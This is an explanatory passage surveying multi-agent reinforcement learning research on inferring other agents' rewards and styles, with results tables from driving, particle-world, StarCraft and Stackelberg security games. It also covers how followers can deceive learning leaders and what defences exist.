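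This method also depends on a single estimate of each driver's character. If the observer thinks a driver is equally likely to be speedy or cautious, a prediction halfway between the two leaves the gap at 12 metres, with no penalty, but the actual penalty averaged over the two possibilities is −0.28. The observer could simulate each possible driver separately and weigh the results, but the gradient-ascent search produces only one character estimate per driver.

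The simulation covers only one step and treats the others' next actions as independent of the observer's own. It can't predict, for instance, that another driver will brake if the observer signals early. Another problem is that the policy learned on a road where everyone moves at the same time, so its response to any observation already allows for the others' usual next move. Feeding it an observation in which the others have already moved one step may count part of their movement twice, although the effect should be small over a short time step.

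### Results on the road

Lee and Kwon divided the 21 vehicles in their simulation into between one and five groups of drivers and assigned each group a different, randomly drawn character. The table gives the average reward over all vehicles.

| Method | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated future, inferred characters | 2899 | 3047 | 2976 | 2948 | 3051 |
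| Simulated future, assumes everyone shares its character | 2899 | 2784 | 2646 | 2566 | 2629 |
| MADDPG | 2763 | 3006 | 2800 | 2933 | 2856 |
| Dreamer | 2911 | 2813 | 2733 | 2631 | 2701 |
| ToMC2 | 3016 | 2812 | 2683 | 2691 | 2511 |
| LIAM | 1913 | 1792 | 1771 | 1683 | 1733 |

The second row is the best test of the inferred characters, because its agent uses the same policy and simulation as the agent that infers characters and differs only in what it believes about the other drivers. Lee and Kwon modelled this second-row agent on the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others think and act as they do. With one group, its belief is correct and the two agents score the same. The agent that infers characters scores 9% more with two groups and 16% more with five.

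Once the drivers differed, an agent that assumed everyone was like itself also did worse than one that made no predictions. Prediction helped when all the drivers belonged to a single group. An observer with a poor idea of the other drivers' priorities may therefore be better off reacting to what they do than planning around its predictions.

The lead over other methods is less consistent. MADDPG, an algorithm that gives its critics access to every agent's observations and actions during training, came within 41 points of Lee and Kwon's method with two groups and within 15 with four. Both methods' scores varied between runs by roughly 100 points or more. The lead was larger with three and five groups. With one group, ToMC2, which models other agents' goals, and Dreamer, which learns to predict how its environment will change, both scored slightly higher than Lee and Kwon's method, but they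 did worse relative to it as the drivers became more varied.

LIAM's low scores are not strong evidence against behaviour codes in general. Lee and Kwon suggest that LIAM needs to model the other agents afresh in each test environment, and point out that earlier work on modelling opponents rarely involved more than four players.

It is unclear which vehicles benefited from the predictions. Lee and Kwon list as a limitation that only one agent in their experiments uses the method, but they report the average reward of all 21. With five groups, the difference of 422 points between the first two rows is about 8,900 points in total, nearly three times the average vehicle's reward. If only one car was making predictions, most of the gain must have gone to the others. That is possible on a circular road, where one driver who avoids sudden braking can smooth the traffic behind it, but the table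 would then be weak evidence about the observer's own reward.

### Results in particle worlds and StarCraft

Lee and Kwon also tested the method in three particle worlds, simple simulations in which agents move around a plane. In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In Adversary, two agents try to reach a goal without revealing it to a third. In Tag, three slow pursuers chase a faster agent.

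| Task | Lee and Kwon's method | Best of three comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | −149.12 | −149.26 |
| Adversary | 10.01 | 9.61 |
| Tag | 14.57 | 15.00 |

The results are effectively ties for Spread and for Tag, where scores varied by about 3 points between runs. On three StarCraft maps with the standard reward for winning, the method won 98.8%, 84.3% and 93.8% of battles, compared with 100%, 82.8% and 85.9% for the best comparison method on each map.

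The agents in these tests all had the same character, so the observer had nothing to infer. The results show that choosing actions from a simulated future works about as well as established methods in other games. Only the driving task provides evidence that inferred characters improve the choice.

In that task the other drivers also kept their policies fixed and made no predictions of their own. If two cars both used the method, each could predict that the other would take a gap between them. Both would then hold back, and they might make the same prediction again at the next step. To avoid this, each car would have to account for the other's predictions about it, which the multi-character policy doesn't represent.

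## Using the inferred style to compete

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player doesn't need to infer its opponent's reward, which is the negative of its own. But it still doesn't know the opponent's skill or habits. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each action a third of the time guarantees an average reward of zero against anyone. If the opponent picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 per round. The player can discover the opponent's preference for rock by counting the opponent's actions.

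Most contests are not zero-sum. A poacher wants ivory or meat and would rather avoid rangers. A driver competing for a gap wants to get home, not to delay anyone else. Even in a StarCraft battle, an opponent may value keeping its units alive as well as winning. In these cases, the opponent's response to the player's new policy depends on reward weights the player doesn't know.

### Committing against an inferred reward

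Suppose a player can commit to a policy before its opponent acts, as the leader does in a Stackelberg game. It predicts how a follower with the estimated weights B̂ would respond to each policy μ, then commits to the policy with the highest value of

Σ_a Σ_c μ(a) · P(c | μ, B̂) · R_leader(a,c)

where a is the leader's action and c the follower's. The probability of c depends on μ, so the leader allows for the follower changing its behaviour when the policy changes.

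The result can be very sensitive to the estimate. Suppose a poacher can go to the North for ivory, which it weights at b, or to the South for meat, which it weights at 1 − b. Rangers guard one area each day, which halves what the poacher gets there. For the rangers, a trip to an unguarded area is a loss of 10 in the North and 4 in the South, and a trip to a guarded area is half that loss. The poacher knows how often they guard each area and always goes where its expected reward is higher.

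| Poacher's b | If rangers always guard the North | If rangers always guard the South |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Poacher goes South, rangers lose 4 | Poacher goes South, rangers lose 2 |
| 0.35 | Poacher goes South, rangers lose 4 | Poacher goes North, rangers lose 10 |

At b = 0.32 the rangers should guard the South, and at b = 0.35 the North. If they estimate b as 0.32 when it is actually 0.35, they expect to lose 2 but lose 10. In a similar case in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, a small error about a poacher's reward leads to a very poor patrol. The paper uses this case to argue that researchers should judge an inferred reward by the policy it produces.

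The rangers can do better by mixing the two patrols. If they guard the North on a share n of days, the poacher stays in the South as long as n is at least 3b − 1, and the rangers lose 2 + 2n. For b = 0.35, the best share is 5%, with a loss of 2.1. But this policy leaves the poacher almost indifferent between North and South. If b is really 0.36, the poacher goes North and the rangers lose 9.75. Guarding the North on 20% of days would keep the poacher in the South for any b up to 0.4 and raise the loss only to 2.4. Rangers who are unsure of b should therefore guard the North somewhat more often than their best estimate of b requires.

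They should also expect the poacher to adapt. While the poacher is in the South, guarding the South every day seems to save another 0.1, but with b = 0.35 the poacher would respond by going North. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* therefore measures a leader's loss against a follower that adapts, rather than using ordinary regret, which holds the follower's policy fixed.

Small errors in the inferred style matter less against an inconsistent opponent. If the rangers guarded only the South, a Boltzmann-rational poacher with λ = 2 would go North about half the time, whether b was 0.32 or 0.35. Against this poacher, guarding the North every day would be best at either value.

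### Estimating a rival's objective while moving

Drivers have no time to commit to a policy and wait for the response. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, combined inference and planning in one loop. In a trajectory game, each player chooses a sequence of controls, such as acceleration and steering, to minimise its own cost. All players must also respect shared limits, such as not colliding. In the main test, a car had to merge onto a busy road without knowing which speed and lane each of the other drivers preferred. It repeated four steps:

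1. Take the other cars' positions and directions over the last 10 time steps, which cover one second.
2. Compute an equilibrium for the current estimate of the drivers' preferences, and compare it with what the cars did.
3. Adjust the estimate to reduce the difference, up to 30 times.
4. Compute an equilibrium for the next second with the new estimate, and carry out the first step of its own part.

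The third step requires knowing how the equilibrium would shift if a preference changed. If F(z,θ) = 0 collects the conditions that an equilibrium z must satisfy when the preferences are θ, then

dz/dθ = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

Suppose the traffic ahead is moving at 20 metres per second and, in equilibrium, the driver of another car travels at the average of that speed and their preferred speed. An observer that thinks the driver prefers 30 will predict a speed of 25. If the car does 27, the observer has to raise its estimate of the preferred speed by 4, to 34, because the car's speed changes by only half as much as the driver's preference.

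The table shows results from 100 simulated merges for each number of cars.

| Method | Collisions, 3 cars | Collisions, 5 cars | Collisions, 7 cars | Error in predicted paths, 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.89 m |
| Earlier method, ignores hard limits during inference | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.01 m |
| Assumes drivers prefer their initial lane and speed | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8.18 m |
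| Assumes cars keep a constant velocity | 28 | 44 | 43 | 3.07 m |

Most of the improvement in safety came from planning for drivers who react to each other. The third method estimated the drivers' preferences poorly and predicted their paths less accurately than the constant-velocity method, yet it collided far less often. Inferring the preferences then reduced collisions among seven cars from eight to one.

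The loop took 0.08 seconds with three cars and 0.68 with seven, so it could keep up with a 0.1-second time step only in the smallest case. A neural network supplying a first guess cut the time for seven cars by more than 60%, but the loop was still too slow. On real hardware, a wheeled robot followed another robot and then a person without knowing where either was heading, and took 0.035 seconds to compute each plan.

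The simulated drivers chose their paths by solving the same kind of game that the observer used to interpret them, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method would work on drivers who reason differently. The method also gives only one estimate per driver. Liu and colleagues suggest extending it to distributions with several peaks, which would let the car plan for a driver who may want either lane.

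### What opponent modelling adds

Three recent studies measured how much a player gains from modelling its opponents. None of them inferred a reward.

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, studied two agents competing for food on small grids, where each could see only two or five squares away. The total amount of food was fixed, so the opponent's reward was known, and the useful thing to infer was where it was going. A transformer used the learner's recent observations to produce a heat map of the opponent's likely destination. Its training labels were added afterwards, based on where the opponent next found food. The learner's policy took the heat map as an extra input.

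The learner trained against a greedy opponent that headed for the nearest food. It then also faced a forager that chose food at random and a tracker that saw the whole map and raced for the food closest to the learner. The table shows how many more food items per game, out of seven, the learner won than a similar agent without a heat map. The last column shows the same comparison with the heat map blanked during play.

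| Opponent | Sight | Advantage | Advantage with heat map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 squares | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 squares | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | 2 squares | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | 5 squares | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 squares | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 squares | 0.02 | −0.10 |

Prediction helped against the foragers but hardly at all against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that predicting a forager's destination gives the learner new information, whereas the tracker's destination is the learner's own position, which the learner already has. On a map with densely placed food, the advantage was also small wherever the simpler agent trained well, because an agent that lost one item could find another nearby.

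These results come from settings where both agents trained successfully. With a less stable training method, the advantage over the simpler agent was larger, even against the tracker, and most of it remained when the heat map was blanked. In those cases, the opponent model had helped mainly by making training more reliable.

Some of the gain may also come from the extra history summarised in the heat map, which the simpler agent did not have. When both agents received a running estimate of where the opponent and the food were, the advantage over the simpler agent fell. Against the greedy opponent, it fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with the longer sight, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with the shorter. Each setting had just three training runs, and the spread for the random forager at two squares was as large as the advantage.

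*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, an agent that sorts its opponents into styles. HORIZON plays Lux AI Season 3, in which two fleets of spaceships meet in five matches on a partly hidden map. After each match, it updates the probabilities that the opponent is aggressive, defensive, territorial or economic. It has a sub-policy for each style and mixes their action probabilities in proportion to the posterior. Unlike STUN, it therefore never has to act on an average style that no opponent has. The labels resemble reward styles, but HORIZON classifies the opponent's behaviour and does not estimate reward weights.

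Over 500 five-match episodes, the full agent won 72% of matches, compared with 68% without the opponent module. It won 77% of episodes with the module and 72% without it, a gap of slightly under two standard errors. Removing the separate memories for the current match and earlier matches hurt more, cutting the match win rate to 63%. From the first match to the fifth, the agent's win rate rose by 16 percentage points with the opponent module and 14 points without it. Most of the agent's adaptation must therefore have come from something other than the module, probably from learning the map's hidden rules.

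*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the third method, MRDG, which is for games with both teammates and opponents. MRDG stores what other agents did in past situations. For each agent in the current game, it retrieves the actions from the most similar situations and takes the most common one. A second network turns these actions into parameters for the first two layers of the observer's policy.

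After training on two StarCraft maps with equal teams, MRDG won 76% of battles on a new map where five units face six. The best of three comparison methods won 58%. In games with mixed motives, MRDG earned 34 in Chicken, compared with 27 for the next best method, and 12.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 9.8. Its lead in Stag Hunt, 14.6 to 13.7, was within the variation between runs. The researchers removed several parts of the method one at a time, but never removed only the information about opponents, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from modelling them.

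### Opponents that pretend

None of these tests included an opponent designed to mislead the player modelling it. An opponent that knows someone is inferring its reward may do better by acting as though it had a different one.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) analyses this for a leader that learns the follower's reward from its responses. One example resembles a bargain over a joint project, where the leader can keep the profit or hand it over, and the follower can join or walk away to an alternative worth α. Each cell gives the leader's reward, then the follower's.

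| Leader | Follower joins | Follower walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the profit | 1, 0 | 0, α |
| Hands it over | 0, 1 | 0, α |

The leader commits to keeping the profit in a share x of rounds, and the follower joins if its own share, 1 − x, is at least α. If α = 0.2 and the leader knows this, it chooses x = 0.8 and earns 0.8, leaving the follower 0.2. But suppose the follower refuses to join whenever x is above 0.1, even though its true α is still 0.2. The leader will conclude that α = 0.9 and choose x = 0.1, so the follower earns 0.9 and the leader 0.1.

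Pretending lowers the follower's reward only while the leader is learning. If the leader tries x = 0.5, the follower refuses to join, which would earn it 0.5, and takes 0.2 instead. Once the leader has settled on x = 0.1, joining is the follower's best choice. More observation doesn't help the leader, because the follower behaves exactly as an honest follower with α = 0.9 would.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can make the leader settle on any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, the most it can guarantee whatever the follower does. Under the false reward, the follower appears to prefer responses that hurt the leader whenever the leader tries for more. The follower can compute such a reward in time polynomial in the size of the game, but it has to know the leader's payoffs. In the bargain, the leader's maximin value is zero, so the follower can take almost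 everything. In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximin value is all the leader could expect from a rational opponent anyway, so the follower gains nothing by pretending.

The poacher can use the same trick. With b = 0.35, it would face rangers who guard the North on 5% of days, and would earn 0.34 per trip from the South. If it acts as though b = 0.6, the rangers will guard the North on 80% of days, and it will earn 0.59 per trip from the South, where it wanted to go anyway. To convince them, it has to go North while they test lower shares. At 50%, this reduces its earnings by 0.23 per trip, so it needs about 19 later trips to recover what it loses over 20 trips of pretence. Deception is therefore most attractive to an opponent that expects the interaction to last a long time.

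A leader can be manipulated even if it doesn't try to infer the follower's rewards. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a no-regret leader that sees only its own rewards. A follower that knows the leader's reward function can stick to a chosen set of responses, and the leader will learn whichever action is best against them. In the bargaining example, such a leader would also end up keeping only 10%.

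Leaders can also mislead followers, much as LILI steered its air hockey opponent's aim. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader first makes one of the follower's actions yield high rewards, which raises that action's average reward in the follower's records. The leader then switches to a policy that benefits itself, under which that action is no longer the follower's best choice. The paper proves that this strategy beats an honest commitment in a defined class of games.

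### What an uninformed player can achieve

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated game in which both players plan for the long run but only one knows the game for certain. Each player chooses an algorithm for playing all the rounds, and the two algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching. Each player's benchmark is its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn as a leader that knew the game.

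They prove that there is always an equilibrium that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value. In some cases, no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its Stackelberg value. The next table shows such a case, where the two games are equally likely. The informed player chooses the row, and its reward comes first in each cell.

| | Game 1, Left | Game 1, Right | Game 2, Left | Game 2, Right |
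|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's rewards are the same in both games, so it can't use them to tell which game it is in. In game 1, the informed player always prefers Top, and the best reply is Left, which earns the uninformed player 1. In game 2, if the uninformed player knew the game, it would commit to Right, the informed player would reply with Bottom, and the uninformed player would earn 2. Its Stackelberg value therefore averages 1.5 across the two games.

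However, the informed player would earn only 0.1 in game 2 if the other player recognised the game. It can earn 1 by always playing Top, as in game 1. The uninformed player can't risk playing Right against Top, because it would lose 32, so it plays Left and earns 1 in both games. With larger payoffs, the same problem arises even if the uninformed player starts with a hint that is almost always correct.

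In a slightly modified version of these games, the uninformed player learns which game it is in but still can't reach its Stackelberg value. If its algorithm used this knowledge to get a higher payoff, the informed player would instead act from the start to hide which game they were playing. Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee for their active learning algorithm doesn't cover such an opponent, because it assumes that the follower responds to the current policy without trying to influence what the leader learns.

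When neither player knows the game for certain, the player who starts with worse information may learn faster from its own rewards, and can then become the informed player after a single round.

### Defences and their price

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proposes that the leader decide before play begins how it will treat each type of follower it might identify, assuming that every follower will pose as whichever type gets the best treatment. Suppose half of all followers in the bargain have α = 0.2 and half have α = 0.9. A leader that trusts what it sees will keep 10% with everyone, because the first group will imitate the second. If it instead commits to keeping 80% whatever it sees, the first group joins, the second walks away, and the leader averages 0.40. It could have averaged 0.45 with honest followers, so the defence leaves it 0.05 worse off and loses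 every deal with followers who really do have good alternatives. If fewer than one follower in eight had α = 0.2, the leader would do better to accept 10% from everyone.

A leader can also limit which rewards it will believe. If it knows that no alternative is worth more than 0.4, a pretender can't push the leader's share below 60%. But if the leader sets the limit too low, it will lose honest followers whose alternatives are worth more than the limit.

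The most cautious defence is the maximin policy, which no deception can exploit. Rangers who guard the North every day never lose more than 5 per trip, whatever the poacher wants. Against the poacher with b = 0.35, they lose 4, compared with 2.1 if they knew the poacher's weights. In the bargaining example, this defence is useless because it guarantees the leader nothing.

Evidence the opponent doesn't control is more promising. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that an uninformed player can reach its Stackelberg value if it receives outside signals that eventually identify the game. Rangers might use ivory prices or seized goods to check what poachers want. The proof assumes that the signals cost nothing, whereas real investigations take money and time. Recordings from before the poacher had any reason to pretend would be cheaper, but they would help only if its weights hadn't changed.
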